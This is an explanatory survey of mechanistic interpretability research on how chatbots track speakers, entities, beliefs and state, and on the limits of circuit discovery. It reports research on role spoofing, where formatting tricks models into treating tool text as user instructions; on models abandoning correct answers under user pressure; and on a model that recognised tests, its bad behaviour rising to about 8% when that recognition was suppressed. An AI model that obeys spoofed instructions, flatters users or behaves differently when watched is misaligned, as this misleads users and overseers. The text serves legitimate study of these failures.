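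One method compares families of networks instead of single ones, because one network can match several programs. Two algorithms count as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To approximate this test, the method creates variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear transformation can turn each into the other with little error.

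If both networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be the closer one only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

$$C = 1 - |2p - 1|,$$

where $p$ is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer. The score is 1 when $p$ is one half, and 0 when the variant is always closer.

For the sorting and counting networks, Sun and Toneva made the variants with the strict training method from InterpBench. The average score of 0.43 among the sorting procedures means the network's own variant was closer in roughly 79% of comparisons, so the test could detect differences even between ways of sorting. The score of 0.01 between sorting and counting means the network's own variant was closer in more than 99% of comparisons.

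Sun and Toneva had no known programs for GPT-2 and Pythia, so they relied on published circuits for indirect object identification. They made ten variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, then compared activations on 200 sentences. The high scores within the Pythia family suggest that a study of the version with 160 million parameters could also explain the one with 2.8 billion. However, two pairs of models from different families were more similar than expected, and they could not fully explain why.

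The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it labels parts of speech, the score was 0.48, higher than the average score between two sorting procedures. They used 0.48 as a baseline and looked for kinds of token that scored higher, such as closing brackets and punctuation at the end of a sentence.

The test also depends on how a network encodes its variables. In Tracr's sorting example, the original network had a separate dimension for each target position, while the compressed one seemed to use a single number. A linear transformation can turn the separate dimensions into the number, but not the reverse. The test might therefore indicate different algorithms when only the encoding had changed. It also requires finding a circuit first, though not naming the algorithm, because the variants are valid only if the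 altered components are irrelevant.

For ELIZA, a researcher could build one transformer that counts the user's earlier messages and another that reads its own earlier replies, then test which one the trained networks resemble more closely.

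## How do present-day chatbots keep track of a conversation?

The networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled had at most four layers, while present-day chatbots have dozens. Researchers studying large models therefore usually choose one thing that a chatbot must keep track of, such as who is speaking, and look for the mechanism behind it. A person could write a short program to track each of these things, but models don't always work the way that program does.

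A finding describes an algorithm if it states the steps and the values passed between them, and if changing those values changes the output in the way those steps imply. Many findings show only where a model holds some information. Nearly all the evidence about how chatbots work internally comes from models with published weights, because outside researchers can test the leading commercial chatbots only through their answers.

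### Who is speaking

Each message in a chatbot's token stream opens with a marker followed by the speaker's role, and text inside a message can't contain the real marker. A program can therefore identify the speaker by finding the last real marker and reading the role after it.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer needs only two attention layers to track who is speaking. The first layer records at each token whether the previous token was a marker. The second attends to the latest role word recorded as following a marker. This circuit is almost the same as an induction head.

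The same two layers can also run less reliable rules. In their construction, the network decides whether the previous message came from the user or from a tool (a program the chatbot can call, such as a web search) by computing a score:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\big((1-w)\,C_j + w\,r_j\big).$$

A positive score means "user" and a negative one means "tool". The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine where the head attends. The value $r_j$ is 1 at the word for the user role, −1 at the word for the tool role and 0 elsewhere, while $C_j$ measures whether the nearby text looks more like a user's or a tool's. The score depends on content alone when $w=0$ and on the role words when $w=1$.

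Another setting determines whether the head responds only to real markers or also to ordinary text laid out like the start of a message. This setting changes no activation or score in a conversation without such misleading text. Training on ordinary conversations therefore does not favor the correct rule, which is to respond only to real markers.

Edelman and colleagues tested which cues large models use by giving them a conversation, quoting a snippet from it and asking whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result. In one version, the snippet came from a passage whose content suited a role other than its true one. In the other, the messages contained random web text, so content gave no clue, but the formatting suggested the wrong speaker.

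Both versions led models to give wrong answers. Misleading content hardly ever caused Gemini 3.6 Flash to answer wrongly, but misleading formatting often did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with content. The results changed with the exact wording of the question, so they don't show that each model uses a fixed mixture of cues, but they do show that none of these models relies only on the simple program. This weakness matters for security because a model may treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction from its user.

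A toy experiment suggests how training produces such mixtures. Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial conversations in which user and tool messages drew their words from different distributions, and the correct reply depended on which kind of message came last. Training began with mostly unlabelled text, as it does for real models, and continued with correctly labelled conversations. In the final stage, half the conversations contained messages whose content was typical of the other role, and the network had to reply according to the true role.

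| Test | Before the final stage | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Correct | Correct |
| Misleading content | Wrong | Correct |
| Misleading formatting | Correct | Wrong |
| Both together | Wrong | Mostly wrong |

The attention patterns changed in the same way. Before the final stage of training, the networks attended almost entirely to nearby content. Afterwards, they attended to the latest role word that seemed to open a message, whether or not a real marker came before it. The networks learned to use structure in the final stage, but no training example had required them to check for the marker.

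The same thing happened in Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. It identified the role correctly in every ordinary conversation and in none of the misleading ones. Further training on misleading content raised its accuracy on new examples of that kind to 100%, but its accuracy on misleading formatting was only 0% to 36%, depending on the format. Training on misleading formatting fixed that problem but left accuracy on misleading content at 0%.

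For the toy networks, the errors and attention patterns point to the same rule, which comes close to identifying an algorithm. Edelman and colleagues still present their construction as an illustration of how such a network could work, not as the circuit it learned. For the large models, the tests rule out one algorithm but do not identify another.

### Who has which property

Suppose a user describes several characters for a story and later asks which one is tall. A conventional program would keep a table with a row for each character. A transformer can instead store each property at the tokens that describe the character and use attention to retrieve it later.

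Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, examined where Qwen3-32B holds this information. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Each character was described in four sentences that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the model's activations at the full stops.

An ordinary probe would assume that a trait always looks the same in the activations. Bogdan and Lindsey wanted to allow for the possibility that "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" look different, so they trained several classifiers together and let a routing step choose between them. The prediction for character $e$ at token $t$ is

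$$\mathbf{p}_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k} \alpha_{e,t,k}\,\mathbf{z}_{k,t}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{z}_{k,t}$ contains classifier $k$'s scores for the 15 traits and $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ is the weight that the routing step gives to that classifier. With one classifier, average accuracy across all characters described so far was 29.7%. It rose to 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. Guessing would give about 7%.

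One classifier specialised in the traits of the character being described, and another in those of the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The two classifiers' weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so they read largely separate directions, and a single token can carry both characters' traits. Traits of earlier characters were much harder to read, except those of the first character.

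The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The researchers found no separate slots for what the user said and what the assistant said. A third slot held characters that whoever was speaking, user or assistant, had described in earlier turns. The user's characters remained readable slightly longer than the assistant's. The results were nearly the same when the user and the assistant described themselves instead of invented characters.

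Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses the information the probes detect. They gave the model short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and changed the activations on Bob's tokens, which also carry information about Alice.

| Question | Effect of changing what Bob's tokens carry about Alice |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | The answer shifts towards another name |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | "Yes" becomes more likely |
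| Is anyone tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Almost none |

Changing Alice's tokens had a large effect on the answers to the last two questions. The model therefore gets Alice's height from where the text describes Alice, even though a probe can also read it from Bob's tokens.

Of the four questions, the one about who came after Alice is closest to having a known algorithm. The model seems to find tokens that record "the previous character was Alice" and read the name there, much as an induction head does with single words. But the evidence comes from patching whole tokens, which also moves any other information those tokens carry about the order of the list. For the other three questions, the experiments mainly show which location the model reads.

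The limits of the prior-entity slot may explain an odd failure. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", a model should be able to name what Bob prepares. But the sentence structure encourages it to attach two people and two actions to the single word "food". Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open-weight models often failed too. Most answered almost perfectly when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models tested, usually answered correctly either way, but the researchers could not inspect their internals to find out how.

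### Who believes what

A conversation can also require a model to track what different people know. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. Carla believes the cup contains coffee but does not know what is in the bottle.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote a program for stories like this one and tested it against Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model. The program numbers the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance, so Carla, the cup and the coffee are all number two. It stores the numbers of the character and the object alongside the number of the drink. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, it looks up the number of the matching drink, then the drink with that number.

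Each of these steps is what the researchers call a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. The first copy, the address, sits next to information that the model may need later. The second, the pointer, sits at the token where the model will need that information. An attention head compares the pointer (in its query) with the addresses (in its keys) and retrieves the information stored with the matching address. An induction head is simpler because it needs only the first copy, which it matches against the current token itself.

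The program makes an unusual prediction. Take a second story in which Carla fills a cup with tea and then Bob fills a bottle with water. The answer to the question about Carla is now "tea", the first drink. If the experimenter copies the final token's activations from this story into the original one, the result should depend on the layer:

| Contents of the final token | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
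| Nothing yet about the answer | Coffee |
| A pointer to the first drink | Beer |
| The word "tea" | Tea |

"Beer" is the wrong answer for both stories. It should appear only if the swap transfers a reference to the first drink, which the model then looks up in the original story. Prakash and colleagues consistently got this answer when they made the swap between layers 34 and 52. When they made it at layer 56 or later, the model gave the second story's drink in all 80 test cases. The second lookup therefore seems to happen between layers 52 and 56.

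The experimenters found the earlier steps in a similar way. The tokens for the characters and objects hold their order in layers 20 to 34, and the drink's token holds the combined record in layers 33 to 38. In one of these tests, they swapped the records of the two drinks without changing the question, and the model named the wrong drink, as the program predicts.

This is the strongest evidence for an algorithm among the large-model studies described here. The program specifies each intermediate value, and interventions on those values produce the predicted answers. The result also doesn't depend on a learned alignment map. Prakash and colleagues learned smaller subspaces for some tests, but swapping the final token's entire state gave the same result.

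The account is less complete when one character can watch another. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, Bob should know about the coffee. The researchers proposed a third lookback, in which the sentence about observing serves as the address. Swapping that sentence's activations changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets were swapped together, as expected if an address and a pointer must match. But with only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

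The evidence also covers a narrow task. The main experiments used short stories built from a template, and only those the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism extends to a second set of stories, but the results don't show what happens when a model gets a belief wrong.

The lookback account fits well with Bogdan and Lindsey's findings, although the two studies used different models. In both, the model stores a fact near the words that introduced it and retrieves it when a question requires it. This suits a chatbot, which processes the early part of a conversation before the user asks about it.

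### What state things are in

Some facts change during a conversation. If a user describes a series of swaps within a row of five objects, the simplest program stores the current order and updates it after each swap. A transformer would need too many layers to follow this program step by step, as with the automaton for ELIZA's memory queue.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, compared four ways in which a transformer might do this task:

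- The *sequential* algorithm updates the order one move at a time, with one layer per move.
- The *parallel* algorithm computes the final order in a fixed number of layers. Such a method is known for three objects.
- The *associative* algorithm combines neighbouring moves into longer ones.
- The *parity-associative* algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then finds the rest with a version of the associative method.

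The associative algorithm works because the grouping of the moves doesn't matter. Doing move 1, then 2, then 3, then 4 has the same result as doing the combination of 1 and 2, then the combination of 3 and 4. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the combined effect of the last $2^{\ell}$ moves up to move $t$, then

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1}.$$

Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so 100 moves need seven layers. The intermediate layers hold the effect that a stretch of moves would have on any starting order, not the order of the objects after some early move.

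Li and colleagues trained Pythia and GPT-2 models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Patching and probing should give different results depending on which algorithm a model uses. If it uses the associative algorithm, the share of positions at which a probe can read the correct order should roughly double with each layer. If it uses the parity version, a probe should also be able to tell from an early layer whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even.

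All the evidence suggested that each model learned one of the two associative algorithms rather than a sequential or parallel one. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which one a model learned. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two. Pythia models usually learned the plain associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity version if they started from random weights.

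The algorithm a model used affected how it failed. Models with the plain algorithm generally handled longer sequences better. Models with the parity version still got odd or even right on sequences too long for them to get the full order right. The researchers could also get pretrained Pythia models to switch to the parity version by first training them to predict only odd or even.

These results identify a family of algorithms fairly well, because several kinds of evidence agree and the alternatives predict different patterns, but they don't identify every step. Li and colleagues say that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm. They only partly specify the second stage of the parity version, and they leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

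ELIZA's queue allows a different shortcut, counting from the last time the queue was full or empty. No shortcut with a fixed number of layers is known for five objects in arbitrary orders. One exists for three objects, but Li and colleagues found no sign that their models had learned it. So the existence of a shortcut is weak evidence that a model will learn it in training.

The models of Li and colleagues received only the moves and never saw their own earlier answers. In a conversation, a chatbot that states the current order after each move can read its last reply and apply one more move. The networks trained on ELIZA conversations relied on their earlier replies in a similar way, so a chatbot might not need the associative algorithm if it has already written down the state.

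### Giving way to the user

Chatbots sometimes give a correct answer and abandon it when the user disagrees. A sensible program would keep the answer unless the user offered a reason to change it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied why models change their answers without such a reason. They mostly used multiple-choice questions, and they added a cue, such as "I think the answer is B", that pointed to a wrong option without giving any real evidence.

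They tested four kinds of cue: the user's opinion, a false earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example with the wrong label. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they patched in each attention head's output from the prompt without the cue and ranked the heads by how many switches to a wrong answer this reversed. Patching the top eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of switches across the four kinds of cue, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. In two models, patching heads chosen using three kinds of cue also reversed 60% to 98% of the switches caused by the fourth.

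The chat format affects these heads. Llama-3.1-8B's base model, which has no training as an assistant, rarely answers correctly in chat format. Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary turns of dialogue before each question. The model then followed the wrong cue on 46% of the questions that it answered correctly without a cue. When the same eight texts appeared without user and assistant roles, it never followed the cue. This comparison was unplanned and covered only 41 items, but it suggests that the conversational format makes a model more likely to use a mechanism it already has.

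The researchers then tested whether the same heads contribute to giving way to the user in a real exchange. The model first answered correctly, the user challenged the answer, and after a scripted reply the model had to answer again. The chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2b each abandoned the correct answer in a little over a third of cases.

| Patched heads | Retractions reversed, Gemma-2-2b | Retractions reversed, Llama-3.1-8B |
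|---|---|---|
| Readers and writers | 75% | 44% |
| Readers alone | 30% | 0% |
| Writers alone | 47% | 46% |
| Random heads | At most 3% | At most 3% |

"Readers" are attention heads that attend most often to the letter of the suggested option. "Writers" are attention heads that have a large effect on the answer but usually attend elsewhere. The researchers had set 50% as the threshold for success, so the test passed in Gemma and failed in Llama. In Llama, the readers contributed nothing, which suggests that a challenge and a suggested answer reach the writers by different routes.

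In a second experiment, the researchers blocked attention to the challenge and the scripted reply in six chosen layers, and retractions almost disappeared in both models. Blocking it in six random layers had no effect, so the chosen layers do matter. The drop itself is less impressive than it looks, because a model without access to the challenge is unlikely to respond to it.

There is limited evidence that a "reader" head finds the suggested letter and passes it to a "writer" head, which then promotes it, as the names imply. The suggested letter also appears in the list of options, so a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose it. Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma, where the writers also passed on the effects of random heads from nearby layers. The study is good evidence for a shared set of components in multiple-choice questions,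 but it doesn't establish what steps they carry out. In free-form answers, patching the heads reversed only 16% of errors in Gemma and 7% in Llama, where patching random heads reversed almost as many.

The circuit seems to respond to correct opinions as well as wrong ones. Reducing Gemma's attention to the user's opinion to a tenth of its normal strength removed 75% of the errors that wrong opinions had added and 76% of the improvement that correct opinions had brought. These results fit a mechanism that gives weight to whatever option the user names, whether or not the user is right.

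### Forgetting an earlier turn

A program could answer a question about the first turn by rereading that turn in the token stream. When a model fails to answer such a question, it may not attend enough to the first turn, or it may retrieve the information in a form that later layers can't use.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't They Remember?*, compared these explanations in models that hold spoken conversations. The user's first utterance had one of ten sounds in the background, such as rain or a car horn. After up to 16 turns, the model answered a multiple-choice question about either that sound or a fact from the first utterance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on the sounds fell from 70% in the shortest conversations to 56% in the longest, while accuracy on the facts fell only from 92% to 84%.

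Lack of attention does not explain these failures well. In the longest conversations, the first turn received more attention than the average later user turn. The model's attention was also about equally concentrated whether it answered correctly or not. When Xiao and colleagues increased attention to the first turn on 80 failed questions, accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points, the same as when they increased attention to a random part of the conversation. They made this change mainly in the last layer, though, and changing a few other layers did not help much more.

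On questions the model got wrong after 16 turns, a probe at layer 25 of 28 could still identify the sound 48% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the information had not disappeared. The researchers then replaced the activations at the final position in that layer with those from another conversation.

| Source of the replacement | Accuracy on failed questions |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 13% |
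| Different sound | 17% |
| Same sound, another failed question | 22% |
| Same sound, correctly answered question | 75% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model stores the sound in a form that doesn't suit the final stages of processing. Their experiment suggests that the problem lies in the representation rather than in a simple lack of attention, but it doesn't show that the form of the representation is the cause. Layer 25 is close to the output, so activations from a correctly answered question about rain may already contain the answer "rain". Copying them would then supply the right answer without repairing the model's memory of the sound. A stronger test would replace activations at an earlier layer, before the model has computed an answer, and check whether the later layers can produce it.

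## How much of a dialogue system can an algorithm explain?

### Conversation without a correct reply

Unlike ELIZA, which has one correct reply to every message, open conversation often allows several. If a user types "I failed my driving test", a chatbot might sympathise, ask what went wrong or suggest booking another test, and no rule determines which. Researchers can't calculate interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) without a program that predicts the output after each swap. The usual search method, top-down circuit discovery, can't supply that program because, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, it can only find circuits for algorithms specified beforehand.

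Researchers who start from circuits still have to define the task. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, in practice they define it as a collection of input-output pairs. This does little harm when the task is to complete a sentence with a name, but if the task were to be a good listener, the choice of examples would determine much of the result in advance.

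Even when there is no single correct reply, the network's weights and formulas are already a program, though one with billions of numbers in it, because they compute one fixed set of probabilities for any given sequence of tokens. Nobody knows whether a much shorter program would give nearly the same probabilities. The work on decompiling small transformers compared each program's output with the network's rather than with the correct answers, and that standard would suit open conversation just as well. A researcher can also specify only one property of the reply. The study of how Llama tracks beliefs, for example, predicted only which drink the model would name. This approach leaves most of what a chatbot writes unexplained.

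### One task, several mechanisms

Even a well-specified task may not have a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao first checked whether the standard method could detect multiple mechanisms. They mixed two tasks in equal parts and searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one circuit. One task was addition, and the other was to name the object in a box after a prompt stated which object was in which box.

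| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show that the tasks use different circuits. The third shows that a single circuit can score well on both, but its score doesn't show that it combines two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither.

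The researchers then looked for the same thing within a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. For each pair of variants, they tested whether each variant's circuit stayed faithful on the other's examples.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
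|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Contents of boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the faithfulness of the circuit for questions about the first of eight objects fell from 0.93 on those questions to 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

The 86 pairs in the middle column are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they may seem. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit for two did not handle sums of three, as one would expect if the longer task includes the shorter one. Only the pairs in the last column, about 5% of the total, strongly suggest different mechanisms. The overlap between circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was a poor guide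 to whether they transferred. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did and 0.54 where both did.

The proposed remedy is to group examples that depend on similar connections before looking for circuits. This separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. The resulting circuits covered different variants in four of those seven cases, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs of variants, the grouping was not consistently better than chance.

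Several mechanisms can form one program, since programs can have branches. ELIZA, for example, handles matched sentences differently from unmatched ones. But a program with branches also includes the condition that determines which branch runs. A set of circuits, one for each kind of example, leaves out that condition, so it doesn't yet explain why the network uses one circuit rather than another for a given sentence.

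### When the branches become a bag of rules

The extreme case would be a network with hundreds of small rules and no recognisable procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models do arithmetic this way. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". When they mean-ablated everything outside their circuit, the model kept 96% of its performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

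Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third does the same for numbers between 140 and 165 (these two are invented). Each neuron raises the scores of several numbers, but 158 is the only one raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and their sorting procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

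They tested the account by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other prompts. Removing neurons of several types that fit a particular prompt reduced performance on that prompt far more than removing the same number of other neurons. The account was less successful at explaining the model's mistakes. Prompts the model got wrong matched more heuristics than those it got right, though in total the heuristics gave the correct answer only slightly less support.

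Later work suggests that the heuristics are more orderly. In the study of how Llama adds months, the neurons that did much of the addition responded at regular intervals. Each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own, but together they produced a total that the model could use for months, weekdays and hours. This fits a shared procedure better than a collection of unrelated rules. Nikankin and colleagues knew of earlier evidence for such periodic features but considered them only part of the mechanism. The variants tested by Rai, Geva and Yao also weakly support a shared procedure, since no pair of addition circuits failed in both directions.

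A long list of heuristics can count as an algorithm if a rule determines how they are combined. ELIZA's script is a list of patterns with a recipe attached to each, and people readily call ELIZA a program because a ranking decides which pattern to use. The bag of heuristics also has such a rule, which is to add up all the scores and choose the highest, so in that sense it is an algorithm. It is more useful to ask how compact the list is and what it predicts. Llama3-8B reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, and 501,501 additions have sums within that limit. A list of 3,200 neurons is much shorter than a table of all those answers, but much longer than the method children learn at school. It is also a poor guide to which sums the model will get wrong.

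Part of the result may also come from the researchers' choices. Nikankin and colleagues note that they defined the types of heuristic themselves and that a model which reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### Explanations that hold only where someone checked

A short description of a network can match it closely on familiar inputs and still fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this on small transformers trained to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The networks' solution resembled a known hand-written algorithm. The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the last bracket still open.

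The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention, a common step before interpreting it, by keeping only the directions along which the queries and keys varied most. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original on nearly all strings with familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions needed for unfamiliar strings.

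A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. When the researchers made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring position, the simplified version was faithful to the original network except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so anyone who relied on the simplified version would have overestimated the network.

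The same problem appeared in four-layer code-completion models trained on Java. Simplified versions of their attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest where a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which behaved like an induction head, reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. There was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

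An obvious remedy is to include unusual inputs when building the explanation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues expect this to help in some cases, but a method that keeps only the largest variations would still drop a feature that matters a great deal but varies very little. They studied small networks and simplified one component at a time, so simplifying a whole circuit could give worse results. For chatbots, the difficulty is that users supply the unusual inputs. Confirming a mechanism on short English stories doesn't show that it holds in a conversation of two hundred messages, half of them in Turkish.

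### What happens between one token and the next

The explanations so far describe a forward pass, which is a single run of the network. A reply takes many forward passes. Because the software usually picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities, two replies to the same question can diverge after one word. People wrote the sampler, the chat template and the code that runs tools, so these parts already have source code. The hard part is explaining what the network and this software do together over many steps.

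An agent, a model that acts through tools, adds an outside world to the loop. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write one step as

$$h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{t+1} = f(\mathcal{E}_t, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is what the agent observes, $h_t$ its record of the past, $a_t$ its action and $\mathcal{E}_t$ the state of the environment, such as a website. The functions $u$, $\pi$ and $f$ update the record, choose the action and change the environment.

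In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, had to choose from a list of possible actions at each step on a live website. It failed in 32.6% of 2,071 actions by choosing something that was not on the list. For example, when it had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list.

A probe could partly predict these errors before the model had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid one, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. Steering, or adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. However, steering lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list to a different text format, so the direction had captured something about the format as well as the error.

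The search for a circuit was less successful. The best combination of attention heads and feedforward layers corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Amplifying a single layer made the model invent actions, but they were gibberish rather than plausible search boxes. The source of the model's information also varied. Scrambling the list usually changed the model's choice if the chosen item appeared nowhere else. But in about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same item before and could take it from its own history.

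Activation patching was also difficult to apply because it needs two runs that differ in one controlled respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the valid action that the model had chosen. This produced an invented action only 38% of the time, and after one step the two runs were on different pages with different histories. No benchmark yet defines a correct explanation of an agent's failure. Ordinary software can prevent invented actions without explaining them by checking whether each action is on the list of valid actions, the same criterion the researchers used to identify the errors.

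Long conversations may have regularities that can't be seen in any single forward pass. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. They converted each reply into a vector of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. When models talked to their own copies, the replies of different models began in much the same region of this vector space, then drifted apart towards regions characteristic of each model. This also happened when they removed the roles of supporter and opponent, and when they repeated some of the debates.

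Pairs of different models usually drew closer together, but not equally. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the final replies of models A and B when each talks to itself, and $m_A$ is A's final reply after talking to B, the pull on A is

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 means that A did not move towards its partner, and 1 means that A moved the whole distance in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more often too.

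This regularity predicts roughly where a conversation will end up but not what the next reply will be, so it is not an algorithm for the dialogue. Ko and Geiping also measured text, not activations. A simple program that moves each model some way towards its partner would not reproduce the results, because the replies also moved sideways by about 0.8 of the distance between $s_A$ and $s_B$. Still, the study gives some reason to think that a long conversation can have a short description even if its individual steps do not.

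### The cost of the search

A computer can't test every possible set of attention heads even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads form $2^{144}$ sets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are intractable, even for methods that don't test every set. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every case of these versions in time polynomial in the size of the network. Some versions stay hard even if the network has few layers or an approximate answer is good enough.

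These are worst-case results: any efficient method would fail on some networks, but trained chatbots may not be among them. The proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention. Transformers contain layers of this kind, so there is little reason to expect the general problem to be easier for them. Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently.

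Practical methods already estimate circuits without guaranteeing that they find the smallest one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced one such method, CircuitLasso, and the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network. This doesn't contradict the proofs, which mainly rule out a general guarantee that a circuit is the best possible. Researchers can still test a particular program that somebody has already proposed.

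### The dispute over goals

Researchers draw different conclusions from these limits. The most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer the whole network. Barez and colleagues recount that a 2020 research programme on "circuits" described neural networks as compositions of interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Their survey still lists complete mechanistic understanding as one of six current research directions.

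Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has given up near-complete reverse-engineering as a goal for its own work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team writes that this goal still feels far out of reach, though more time and investment might change that. It now chooses a practical problem first and measures progress on a related task with a clear result. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into interpretable features, and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed the activations. It concluded that it had learned far more from practical tests. For example, the team expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not.

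The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's audit of its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test. Nanda reports that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

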